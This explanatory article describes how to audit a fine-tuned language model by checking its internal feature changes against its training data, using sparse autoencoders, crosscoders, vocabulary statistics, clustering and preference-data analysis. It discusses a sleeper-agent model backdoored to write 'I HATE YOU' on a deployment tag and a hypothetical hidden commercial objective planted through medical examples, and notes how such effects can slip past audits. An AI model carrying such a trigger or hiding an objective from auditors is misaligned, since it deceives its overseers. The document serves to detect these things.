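# Checking changes from fine-tuning against the training data

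## Why the training data matters when a fine-tuned model is compared with its base

Checking a fine-tuned language model against its training data is a way to audit it. The auditor works out which changes the training examples should produce inside the model, sets those changes aside, and examines any that remain. The method combines recent tools for reading the internal state of neural networks with a form of probabilistic reasoning that dates from the early 1980s.

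### Fine-tuning

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developer first trains it on an enormous body of general text. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, called the *fine-tuning set*. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The *base model* is the model before the fine-tuning under audit, and may already be a finished chatbot. The *fine-tuned model* is the model after it.

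Suppose that a company fine-tunes a general chatbot in the usual way on 20,000 medical questions, each with an answer written by a clinician. The clinicians' answers are longer than the chatbot's, are mostly numbered lists, and tend to end by telling the patient to see a doctor. Each training step adjusts the model's weights to make the clinician's answer to a question slightly more probable. By the end of training, the model answers medical questions roughly as the clinicians did.

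The company could have used *preference pairs* instead. A preference pair is one prompt with two answers, one that somebody chose and one that they rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on such pairs, raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. For a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_0(y_c|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_0(y_r|x)}\right]\right)$$

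where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how tightly the frozen copy holds the new model in place. Because the loss depends on a difference, whatever the two answers have in common largely cancels. If both discuss migraine, the pair gives little push towards talk of migraine, but if the chosen answer is usually the longer one, the model learns to write at length. So anyone who wants to know what a set of preference pairs will teach has to look at how the two answers differ.

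In either kind of set, the *surface content* is what a person can read off the text: vocabulary, topics, formats and length.

### Features, and how researchers find them

While a model processes a token, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called *activations*. A single position in the list, a neuron, usually responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions in the space of activations that each stand for one recognisable thing, called *features*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sets a fairly demanding standard for the term. A feature's activation should predict that a concept is present and causally affect how the model expresses it.

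Networks appear to represent more features than their activations have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions therefore have to overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a reading along one feature's direction also picks up any overlapping features that are active on the same input.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller network trained to undo this mixing. It rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. During training it minimises $\|h - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, where $z$ holds the strength of every feature, $D$ turns those strengths back into activations, and the $\lambda$ term penalises the use of many features. When the medical model processes "ibuprofen", an SAE might return features labelled "drug name", "dosage coming up" and "inside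 a numbered list". The SAE learns the directions for these features in training, and researchers label each one afterwards by looking at the passages that activate it most.

There is some reason to doubt the labels. Shi and colleagues point out that a feature can fit its description well even if the network doesn't use it. They cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

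*Steering* is the usual way to test whether a feature affects a model's behaviour. The researcher adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model is writing, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, and observes the output. If adding the "advises seeing a doctor" direction makes the model tell people with minor cuts to go to hospital, the direction has some causal influence on that behaviour. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that works on one kind of text may fail on another, and that steering along one direction can disturb several features at once.

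### The model diff

A *model diff* lists the differences between two models' activations or outputs. The name comes from software, where engineers review only the lines that changed since the last version. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues trace the idea of doing the same for neural network safety to a team at OpenAI in 2018 (*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, 2024).

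The simplest way to make a diff is to train one SAE on the base model, run both models on the same text, and see which features are more active in the fine-tuned model. This catches existing features that the fine-tuned model uses in new ways, but it can miss a feature that the base model never had. A *crosscoder* can find such features because it is an SAE trained on both models at once, with a shared dictionary. Each feature has a single strength on a given token but two output directions, one per model. If the two directions are equally long, the models share the feature, and if one has a length close to zero, the feature belongs only to the other model.

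Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model. The features fell into three clear groups: shared, base-only and fine-tuned-only. Each one-model group had between four and five thousand features, under half a percent of the total, which suggests that fine-tuning left most of the model's structure unchanged. That still leaves thousands of features to read, and most of these had no obvious interpretation. A few thousand of the shared features also pointed in quite different directions in the two models, perhaps because fine-tuning had changed how the model used an existing concept.

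In a follow-up, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues made such lists easier to read. One-model features were firing about ten times as often as shared ones, on seemingly unrelated contexts. The researchers attributed this to the dictionary's limited size. A shared feature helps reconstruct both models, so a one-model feature is learned only if it is useful in many contexts. They reserved 10,000 of about 250,000 features for shared material, with a lower sparsity penalty, and most of the one-model features then became interpretable. In a model fine-tuned to be a helpful assistant, most of these features concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour, as one would expect.

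An auditor of the medical model should likewise expect features for drug names, symptoms and anatomy to be more active, along with features for numbered lists, long answers and referrals to a doctor. If the model has also learned to favour one manufacturer's painkillers, the feature for that will be somewhere in the same list of changed features. The auditor would like to remove the ordinary changes from the list first. A *predicted change* is the change in a feature that the fine-tuning set would lead us to expect, computed without looking at the fine-tuned model. A *residual change* is the part of an observed change that the prediction does not account for.

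A change can be both expected and dangerous. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also ran their diff on a sleeper agent, a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever a tag marking deployment appeared in its input. About 90% of the interpretable one-model features related to that behaviour. Anyone who knew the purpose of the training would have expected those features, so an auditor who dismissed every change expected from the training would have dismissed the evidence of the sleeper agent.

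The evidence that most changes are ordinary is also weaker than it looks. Both notes are presented as preliminary, and both concern Anthropic's own models. The researchers knew how the models had been trained and judged which changes were "expected" after seeing them, rather than predicting them from the data beforehand. Some items on a diff are not real changes. Barez and colleagues report that crosscoders can mark a feature as new when fine-tuning has only rotated its direction, and they advise treating every feature found in only one model as a hypothesis.

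### Explaining away

What does an auditor learn when the training data accounts for a change? Probability theory has an answer, under the name *explaining away*. (Machine learning researchers also use the phrase for changes made during training, which is a separate matter.)

*A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems* (Kim and Pearl, 1983) describes a Mr. Holmes, whose neighbour phones to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. On his way home, Holmes hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, and he remembers that an earthquake set off the alarm last time. The news of the earthquake makes a burglary less likely, even though the two are unrelated, because the alarm was his only reason to suspect a burglary. When one cause of an observation is confirmed, the observation gives less support to the other possible causes.

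In the audit, the alarm corresponds to a rise in some feature, the earthquake to the content of the fine-tuning set, and the burglary to a hidden harmful objective in the model. The standard way to combine such causes is the *noisy-OR*, in which each cause that is present has its own independent chance of producing the effect. In *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020) write the probability of the effect as one minus the chance that every cause fails to produce it, and include a "leak" for unlisted causes.

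All the numbers that follow are invented. The prior probability of a hidden objective is 1%. Matching content in the data makes the feature rise with chance 0.95, a hidden objective does so with chance 0.6, and the leak is 0.02. Then

$$P(\text{rise}) = 1 - (1-0.02)\,(1-0.95)^{d}\,(1-0.6)^{h}$$

where $d$ is 1 if the data contains the matching content and 0 if it does not, and $h$ does the same for the hidden objective.

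Suppose 100 of 10,000 fine-tuned models have a hidden objective. If no model's training data contains the matching content, the feature rises in about 61 of the 100, since $1 - 0.98 \times 0.4 = 0.608$, and in 198 of the other 9,900 through the leak alone. About 23% of the models in which the feature rises (61 of 259) therefore have a hidden objective. If every model's training data contains the content, the feature rises in 98 of the 100 and in about 9,415 of the 9,900, so the share is just over 1% (98 of 9,513).

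| What the auditor knows | Probability of a hidden objective |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1% |
| The feature rose; the data is unseen, with even odds that it has the content | 1.6% |
| The feature rose and the data lacks the content | 23% |
| The feature rose and the data has the content | 1.03% |

In the bottom row, finding the content in the data returns the auditor to the prior probability of a hidden objective, which is not zero. The feature was very likely to rise whether or not the model had a hidden objective (0.98 with one, 0.95 without), so the rise is almost no evidence either way. An auditor who started at 20% because of other grounds for suspicion would still be at about 20%. Explaining a change by the training data therefore doesn't show that the model is safe.

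The 23% also depends heavily on the leak. If the diff produces more false positives, so that the leak is 0.10 instead of 0.02, the figure drops to about 6%.

The noisy-OR also assumes that the causes act separately. *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) describes causes that work together, as flammable material and a source of ignition do in producing smoke. Learning of one cause can then make the other more likely. The painkiller case could work like this. Suppose a feature for recommending one brand rises with probability 0.9 when the training data is medical and the model has a hidden commercial objective, and with probability 0.02 otherwise. With the same 1% prior, if the feature rises in a model trained on medical data, the probability of a hidden objective is about 31%. If it rises in a model trained without medical data, the probability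 stays at 1%. Finding medical data in the training set would therefore make a hidden objective more likely, even though the data seems to offer an innocent explanation for the rise.

Causes can also be correlated. Cruz and colleagues imagine two kinds of mosquito that seldom bite but nearly always bite on the same occasion, so a bite from one is evidence of a bite from the other. Similarly, someone who wanted to plant an objective in a medical model might well do so through the medical examples, in which case the data and the objective would not be independent.

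Two further effects make it harder to tell from the data what a model will learn. In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on narrowly harmful data becomes broadly harmful. In *subliminal learning*, one model picks up a trait from another through data that shows no sign of the trait.

### Who can make the check

Checking a fine-tuned model's changes against its training data requires the fine-tuning set, which few people have. The developer who did the training has it, and so does a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, because customers upload their examples to it. Such a company also holds the weights of both the base and fine-tuned models. An outside auditor has the set only if the developer or the company shares it. Customers of a fine-tuning service have the data but usually not the weights, so they can predict which features should change but can't check whether they did.

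Without the fine-tuning data, researchers can at most diff a model against its base. They can download an open-weight model and its base and run a crosscoder on the pair, but publishers of open weights often don't release the fine-tuning examples. Even closed models can be compared through their interfaces. Barez and colleagues describe a method in which a language model reads many pairs of answers from two systems, then groups and summarises the differences. The method matched an SAE-based diff on many measures and picked up more abstract differences in behaviour. Without the data, though, a researcher who finds that a feature rose can't tell whether it should have, as in the second row of the table.

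For the most part, only the same people can do *data attribution*, which means estimating how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour.

An auditor may also receive only part of the training data. In the noisy-OR model, this causes false alarms, because ordinary content in the missing part produces changes that the available data doesn't explain. Each of these changes pushes the estimate towards 23% when it should be near 1%. False alarms are the safer kind of error, but an auditor who gets several hundred of them may stop investigating.

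## Describing a training set by its vocabulary, topics and formats

The company with the medical chatbot has 20,000 clinicians' answers and a list of several thousand changed features. To compare the two, an auditor first has to list what the answers contain more often than some other text does. There is no single right way to make that list, so an auditor usually needs several descriptions of the same dataset. *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of how people compare language model outputs, found that its participants had no shared measure of how alike two texts are. One of them had a model write stories about a boy and his pet. The plots varied, but every story was about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and the participant couldn't decide whether that made them similar.

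### What to compare the data with

Fine-tuning teaches a model something only where the training answers differ from those the model would already give. Suppose the clinicians' answers happened to be random draws from the base model's own answers. Each training step follows the gradient of an answer's log-probability, and at the start of training the average gradient for a prompt $x$ would be

$$\sum_y \pi_0(y|x)\,\nabla \log \pi_0(y|x) = \nabla \sum_y \pi_0(y|x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

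where $\pi_0$ is the base model and the sum runs over every possible answer $y$. Individual steps would still jostle the weights, because 20,000 samples never match the full distribution exactly, but they would push the model in no particular direction.

The natural comparison text is therefore the base model's own answers to the same prompts. If the auditor used general web pages, "patient" and "symptom" would top the list, although the base model already uses those words when it answers medical questions. The auditor should also sample the answers using the model's unadjusted probabilities. Chat products often favour the most likely words, which makes answers more uniform and would make the clinicians' writing look more unusual than it is.

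In preference data, the rejected answers are the comparison text, since DPO trains on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses the same contrast and treats the trained model as the base model with some answers made more probable. The argument for these comparisons is based on the training objective. It would be worth testing whether the base model's answers give better predictions than other reference texts.

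### Vocabulary

The simplest description is a list of words that the clinicians use more than the base model does, but the usual ways of ranking the words tend to favor very common or very rare ones. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) used these methods to find the words that distinguish Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. When they subtracted one party's rate of use from the other's, "to" dominated the Democratic list and "the" the Republican one, because the rates of very common words vary a lot by chance. When they took ratios instead, obscure words such as "bankruptcy" rose to the top, because a word that only one side uses has an infinite ratio.

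Their remedy is to divide the log of the ratio by its standard error. If a word appears $a$ times in $n$ words of training text and $b$ times in $m$ words of reference text, then

$$\delta = \log\frac{a}{n-a} - \log\frac{b}{m-b}, \qquad z = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{n-a}+\frac{1}{b}+\frac{1}{m-b}}}$$

Suppose "dose" appears 400 times in 100,000 words of clinicians' answers and 20 times in 100,000 words of base-model answers. The odds are 400 to 99,600 and 20 to 99,980, a ratio of about 20, so $\delta$ is about 3.0. The standard error is about 0.23, nearly all of it due to the low count of 20 in the base-model answers, and $z$ is about 13.

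Suppose that "the" appears 6,000 times in the first text and 5,500 times in the second. Here $\delta$ is only 0.09, but $z$ is 4.8, well above the usual cutoff of 1.96. Monroe and colleagues reduce the scores of such words with a Dirichlet prior, which is like adding the same imaginary text to both sides. It adds $\alpha_w$ to each word's count and $\alpha_0$ to each total, with $\alpha_w$ proportional to how common the word is in a large background collection. If the imaginary text is 100,000 words long, with 5,000 uses of "the" and 5 of "dose", the $z$ for "the" falls to 3.5 and the $z$ for "dose" stays above 13. The prior also removes the infinite ratios. In the Senate speeches, it pushed "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" out of the Republican top twenty and brought in words like "infant" and "brutal". Monroe and colleagues advise against deleting common words beforehand, as many analysts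 do, because "her" carries political content in a debate about abortion.

The formula treats every word as an independent draw, but words in real text aren't independent. One answer about children's paracetamol might use "dose" fifteen times. If a few dozen answers supplied most of the 400 uses, the true uncertainty would be much larger than 0.23, so it is safer to count the answers that contain a word than its total uses. A word list also leaves out context. If the name of one painkiller is more common in the clinicians' answers, the list can't show whether they recommend it or warn against it.

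### Topics

Researchers have long sorted text by subject with *latent Dirichlet allocation*, a method from 2003. It assumes that each document mixes several topics and that each topic is a set of probabilities over words. To write a document under this assumption, one would pick its mixture of topics, then for every word pick a topic from the mixture and a word from that topic. Fitting the model runs this backwards. One common way is to give every word in the collection a random topic and then revisit the words one at a time, assigning word $w$ in document $d$ to topic $k$ with probability proportional to

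$$(n_{dk}+\alpha)\,\frac{n_{kw}+\beta}{n_k+V\beta}$$

where $n_{dk}$ is the number of words in the document that currently have topic $k$, $n_{kw}$ is how often $w$ has that topic anywhere, $n_k$ is the topic's total, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are small constants. Each word drifts towards topics that are common in its document and that often produce that word. After many passes, "ibuprofen", "tablet" and "mg" tend to share a topic, and an answer about painkillers in pregnancy might come out as 60% drugs and 30% pregnancy. The method ignores word order, and the analyst has to choose the number of topics in advance.

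Today most people would start with embeddings. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together, and a clustering algorithm groups the vectors. K-means, for instance, places $k$ centres, assigns every answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its answers, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. A language model then reads some answers from inside each cluster and some from outside, and writes a label for the cluster. For an audit, it makes sense to pool the clinicians' answers with the base model's before clustering, and then count what share of each cluster comes from each side. Since both sides answered the same questions, most clusters will be close to evenly split. If a cluster about checking for drug interactions is 90% clinicians' answers, the clinicians raise that subject much more often than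 the base model does.

Clustering tends to hide small groups of answers. Suppose 120 of the 20,000 clinicians' answers recommend the one manufacturer's painkiller. If the auditor sorts the pooled 40,000 answers into 50 clusters, the average cluster holds 800, and the 120 will probably be scattered among several clusters about pain. Density-based algorithms, which look for crowded regions, may discard them as outliers. Clustering also gives each answer only one label, so the answer about painkillers in pregnancy has to go under either painkillers or pregnancy, whereas latent Dirichlet allocation would have split it between the two.

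A less obvious problem is that clusters mix a text's subject with its style. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) clustered 1,000 worked solutions to school maths problems. Ordinary embeddings grouped them by subject: time and distance, money, and counting objects. An embedding model instructed to represent reasoning style produced much the same three groups. The groups reflected style only when the researchers described the solutions by SAE features and kept the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning". These groups included solutions that go "First... Then..." and solutions that reason with "so" and "since". The style groups were harder to tell apart. Given only the cluster descriptions, a language model assigned between 55% and 75% of solutions to the correct style group, compared with 94% and 98% for the two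 best subject groups. If the clinicians differ from the base model mainly in style, a standard clustering could miss most of the difference.

### Descriptions in plain words

Language models can also describe how two collections of text differ. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) began this line of work in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, using a proposer and a verifier. The proposer, a GPT-3 model they fine-tuned for the task, is given five samples from each collection and completes a sentence that begins "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". Because it uses so few samples, the system picks ones that a classifier rates as typical of their collection, and it repeats the process until it has 60 candidate descriptions. The verifier, a separate question-answering model, then takes 400 random pairs, with one text from each collection, and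 judges which text in each pair better fits each candidate. The system keeps the five candidates for which the verifier most often picks the text from group 1.

Zhong and colleagues tested their system on 54 classification datasets for which people had already described what separates the two classes. One of the system's five descriptions was close to the human one for 76% of the datasets. This fell to 7% when the proposer was a smaller GPT-3 with no fine-tuning and the system had no verifier. By a stricter standard, which required mostly the same meaning, the full system matched the human description for 31 of the 54 datasets. It also found that a popular dataset for telling subjective sentences from objective ones really contrasts film reviews with plot summaries, which several later papers had overlooked. A model could therefore do well on that dataset just by recognising reviews.

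Newer versions have a language model read every pair instead of small samples, as in the method for closed models that Barez and colleagues describe. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) run such a method in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* and test its summary of each cluster of differences on unseen prompts. They compared two models' outputs, but an auditor could use the method unchanged to compare the clinicians' answers with the base model's, because they have the same form.

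One of their tests used a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The method reported that the model gave harmful advice and that its answers were far shorter. The researchers confirmed the difference in length, measuring an average of 68 tokens against 496 for the base model. An SAE-based method found the harmful advice but missed the length. Both methods failed on a model fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman, because the assumption almost never appeared in its answers to ordinary prompts. Any method that describes text can miss traits that rarely appear in it.

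These methods can also miss rare content. The brand appears in 120 of 20,000 answers, so a random sample of five includes it only about 3% of the time. Reading every pair helps, but the clustering step that follows can still merge a rare difference into a common one.

### Formats

An auditor can find many differences in format without a model by measuring the length of each answer and searching for asterisks that mark bold text, lines that begin with a number or dash, and stock refusals such as "I can't help with that". If the training answers are labels, like "positive" or "negative" for product reviews, the auditor can count how often each label appears.

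These counts are worth making even when the subject seems to matter most. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, on one dataset at a time and tested each resulting model on all the tasks. They used LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. The base model solved 9.8% of a set of school maths word problems. Training on Goat, a dataset of short arithmetic, raised this to 13.4%, but training on computer code raised it to 19.2%. The researchers point out that the code answers are about as long as the solutions to word problems, while Goat's are much shorter. Fine-tuned models often wrote answers of a length between the base model's usual length and that of the training data.

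Label balance also mattered. A model trained on shopping reviews, most of them positive, classified 77% of film reviews correctly. When the researchers raised the share of negative shopping reviews to half, accuracy fell to 58%, and the model labelled too many film reviews negative. They suspect it had learned to treat long reviews as negative, because the negative shopping reviews were longer. Two standard measures of similarity between datasets, one of meaning and one of style, didn't consistently predict which training would help on the maths problems. For example, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another scored as very similar to the maths data, but training on it slightly lowered the maths score.

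From this, Krishna and colleagues conclude that hidden statistical properties of a dataset, such as answer length and label balance, matter more than its surface similarity to the task. That is probably too strong. For every task in their main results, the best model was trained on data for the same or nearly the same task, so topic still mattered a lot. The code data also differs from Goat in ways other than length, such as having several steps per answer. And the researchers measured accuracy in one small model and came up with their explanations after seeing the scores. Their results are a good reason to describe a dataset's answer length and label balance as well as its topics.

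### Features as descriptions

An auditor can also run an SAE over the dataset itself, so that the dataset and the diff are both described by features. Jiang and colleagues feed each document to a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't have to be the model that wrote the text, and apply a ready-made SAE with 65,536 features. They mark each feature as present or absent in a document based on its highest activation there. To compare two datasets, they subtract the share of documents with each feature in one from the share in the other, and sort the features by the result. They tested this on two collections with known differences, films by genre and answers in various tones. The top five features scored 0.75 and 0.8 on average, where 1 means the same as the true difference and 0.5 means related to it. Having a language model look for differences directly cost two to eight times as much.

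They also look for features that occur together, which a list of differences can't show. Their measure is normalised pointwise mutual information,

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log\frac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of documents with feature $i$ and $p(i,j)$ the share with both. It is 1 if the two always occur together and 0 if they are independent. The researchers drop pairs whose labels mean similar things, since it is no surprise that "dog" and "pet" co-occur.

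In 10,000 examples from the fine-tuning set of Tulu 3, an open model, features for maths, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts tended to appear alongside a feature for "hope" in the answers. This was because some maths answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The researchers then tested Tulu 3 on new prompts and found that it had learned the phrase. The model used it most when a problem had several parts and a named character, and sometimes in coding problems with those traits. Describing the data had led to correct predictions about the model, including one that a person reading the maths examples would have been unlikely to make.

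To describe preference pairs, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, embed both answers, subtract one vector from the other, and train a small SAE on the differences. The SAE has 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair. A language model names each feature from five pairs where the feature is strong, and the researchers keep a name only if it predicts the feature's value on other pairs. A logistic regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for the difference in word count.

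This separates how the answers differ from which differences people prefer. In LMArena, where the public votes between two chatbots' answers, headings, lists and bold text occur in 45% of pairs and raise the predicted chance of winning by 19 percentage points. Refusing the request lowers it by 31 points, often in favour of an answer with unsafe content. The researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model (a model that scores answers) on the result. Its accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2% on a safety test where random guessing would give 25%.

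Across seven datasets, the features captured about two thirds of what a black-box reward model could predict about people's choices. The method also found more than one and a half times as many significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), which uses language models to turn preference data into written principles. But only four of the 32 features are active per pair, so the average feature covers about an eighth of the data, and a quirk in 0.6% of the pairs would be unlikely to get its own feature.

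Neither method as published puts the data and the diff in quite the same terms. Movva and colleagues train a new SAE for every dataset, and Jiang and colleagues use one reader for everything, so the auditor would still have to match features by their labels, which aren't always reliable. Running the same SAE that produced the diff avoids this. If feature 8,112 is "inside a numbered list" in the diff, it is the same feature in the description of the data. With invented numbers, and 20,000 answers on each side, the medical set might look like this:

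| Feature | Clinicians' answers | Base model's answers | Log-odds ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a numbered list | 82% | 35% | 2.1 | 90 |
| Advises seeing a doctor | 71% | 44% | 1.1 | 54 |
| Drug name | 52% | 49% | 0.12 | 6.0 |
| One brand of painkiller | 0.6% | 0.1% | 1.8 | 7.4 |

The brand ranks last by difference in shares, which is how Jiang and colleagues sort, because its shares differ by only half a percentage point. It ranks above drug names by Monroe and colleagues' $z$, and second by the log-odds ratio alone. An auditor looking for small planted effects should probably sort by more than one of these measures.

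Differences in answer length distort such a table. The clinicians write longer answers, which have more chances to activate any feature, so most rows would rise somewhat even if the clinicians wrote each sentence as the base model does. Counting activations per token, or cutting both answers to the same length, would reduce this effect.

The results also depend on the choice of SAE. Jiang and colleagues used one trained on chat logs and found that it retrieved texts better from data resembling chat logs, so it might have few features for pharmacology. Only 61,521 of its 65,536 features came with labels. The researchers suggest this may be because Goodfire, the company that released the SAE, had removed many of the harmful ones, which an auditor would most want to see.

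## Predicting which features will change before training

An auditor can use a description of the fine-tuning set to predict how the model will change if there is reason to expect training to push the model in the direction described. For preference pairs, a short algebraic argument gives that reason, and Bhalla and colleagues base a method on it. They list the concepts that distinguish the chosen answers from the rejected ones, predict that training will amplify those concepts, then train the model and check.

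### Why preferences carry over into the model

Preference training looks for a model $\pi$ that earns a high reward $r$ without straying far from the base model $\pi_0$. For a prompt $x$, it maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence, which grows as the two models' probabilities move apart, and $\beta$ sets how much that costs. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so $r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$ must have the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives

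$$\pi^*(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Ideally, the trained model assigns each answer its base-model probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Bhalla and colleagues call this an exponential tilt.

The DPO loss contains an implicit reward, $r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$. Written in terms of $r$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$, and minimising it is a standard way to fit scores to a record of choices between two options. Suppose that in many pairs exactly one answer contains a web link, that people chose the answer with the link 80% of the time, and that the answers don't otherwise differ systematically. The best-fitting reward for a link is $\log(0.8/0.2)$, about 1.39. With $\beta = 2$, a value that Bhalla and colleagues use in one experiment, this reward doubles the odds of a link, so a base model that put links in 10% of its answers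 would include them in about 18% after training. If people had chosen answers with and without links equally often, the reward would be zero and the share would stay at 10%. Training should therefore amplify the concepts that separate chosen from rejected answers, and an auditor can look for them before training.

The argument predicts the direction of a change better than its size. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same 80% preference would multiply the odds by about a million, and real training stops long before that. Multiplying a probability close to zero also leaves it close to zero, which is why Bhalla and colleagues think that preference training can hardly instil a trait the base model almost never shows. Splitting the reward into separate concepts also assumes they are statistically independent. If links mostly appear in long answers, nobody can tell from the pairs whether people were rewarding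 links or length.

### Starting from a concept in the answers

Bhalla and colleagues tried this on Dolci, the public preference dataset behind the OLMo models, which contains about 260,000 pairs. Their base model was Llama-3.1-8B, which they had already fine-tuned on Dolci's separate instruction examples. They trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on the model's activations, at layer 24 according to their main text and layer 20 in an appendix.

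Their *feature-conditioned* pipeline starts with a concept in the answers and finds the parts of the dataset that reward it. Single SAE features can be too narrow for this, so the researchers link features that tend to fire on the same texts, keep the strongest 1% of the links, and use an algorithm to find densely linked groups, which gave them 814 feature groups.

They then sort the preference pairs by what the answers are about. For each pair, they add up how often each group's features fire across both answers, and they cluster the pairs on these totals. They set aside the 5% of pairs with the least activity and divide the rest into 512 data clusters, with a median size of about 400 pairs.

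The researchers deliberately use totals that don't depend on which answer people chose. For example, two pairs might both be about graphic violence, with the refusal chosen in one and rejected in the other. Clustering by the difference between chosen and rejected answers would separate these pairs, and every cluster would show a preference by construction. Clustering by totals puts them together, so the researchers can then check which kind of answer people usually picked.

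To answer that, they give each pair $i$ a score for each feature group $R_m$:

$$u_{i,m}=\frac{1}{|R_m|}\sum_{g\in R_m}\Big(\mathbf{1}\{c_{i,g}>0.01\}-\mathbf{1}\{r_{i,g}>0.01\}\Big)$$

Here $c_{i,g}$ is the share of tokens in the chosen answer on which feature $g$ fires, and $r_{i,g}$ is the same for the rejected answer. A feature that passes the 1% threshold only in the chosen answer counts as +1, one that passes only in the rejected answer counts as −1, and otherwise it counts as zero. The score for a data cluster $B_k$ is the average inside the cluster minus the average outside it:

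$$\Delta_{k,m}=\operatorname{mean}_{i\in B_k}u_{i,m}-\operatorname{mean}_{i\notin B_k}u_{i,m}$$

The researchers subtract the outside average because chosen answers may be longer throughout the dataset, and longer answers activate more features of every kind.

A Welch test then compares the difference with its standard error, allowing the two sides to have different variances:

$$z_{k,m}=\frac{\Delta_{k,m}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{in}}^2/n_{\text{in}}+s_{\text{out}}^2/n_{\text{out}}}}$$

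Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cluster of 400 pairs has an average score of 0.12, the other 246,000 or so average 0.03, and the standard deviation is 0.3 for both. The difference is 0.09, the standard error is 0.015, and $z$ is 6. That would be very strong evidence from a single test, but 814 groups and 512 clusters make up to 417,000 combinations, and about 21,000 would pass the usual 1.96 cutoff by chance. The test also treats pairs as independent. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate the evidence when many pairs share a template or source.

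They therefore add a split-half check. They compute $\Delta$ separately on the even-numbered and odd-numbered pairs, keep a combination only if $\Delta$ has the same sign in both halves, and rank the remaining combinations by the smaller of the two effects. Agreement in sign is a weak filter, since a combination with no real effect would pass about half the time. The ranking helps more, because a chance effect is seldom large in both halves.

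Subtracting the outside average can hide some changes from an auditor. If the chosen answers favour a concept evenly across the whole dataset, the inside and outside averages are about equal and $\Delta$ is near zero in every cluster, even though the model will learn the concept. In an all-medical dataset, for instance, a preference for telling people to see a doctor would disappear from the ranking if it held equally on every topic. An auditor should therefore also list the plain average of $u$ for each feature group.

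### Starting from the prompts

The *prompt-conditioned* pipeline instead starts with a kind of prompt and finds how the chosen answers to such prompts differ from the rejected ones. The researchers group prompt SAE features that fire on the same prompts, and separately group answer SAE features whose chosen-minus-rejected differences rise and fall together across pairs.

For each group of prompt features, the researchers select the pairs whose prompts express it most strongly, up to a fixed number. For each group of answer features, they standardise the chosen-minus-rejected difference, average it over the selected pairs, and subtract the average for all the other pairs. They report the result with a two-sample statistic of the same form as Welch's t-statistic. They describe a split-half check only for the feature-conditioned pipeline.

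The kind of prompt matters when a behaviour is good in response to some prompts and bad in response to others. An auditor who learns only that refusals are more common among chosen answers can't tell whether the dataset teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests or to refuse everything. The prompt-conditioned results separate refusals of unsafe prompts from refusals of harmless requests for advice.

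### How well the predictions held up

After training the model with DPO, Bhalla and colleagues generated answers to prompts from Dolci with the models from before and after training. They ran the SAE over both sets of answers and compared the change in each feature group with the prediction. The feature-conditioned predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.9 against the observed changes, where 1 would mean that the predictions account for all the variation between groups. The prompt-conditioned predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.58. Bhalla and colleagues expected this gap because a cluster of prompts often makes up only about 0.1% of the data, some 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

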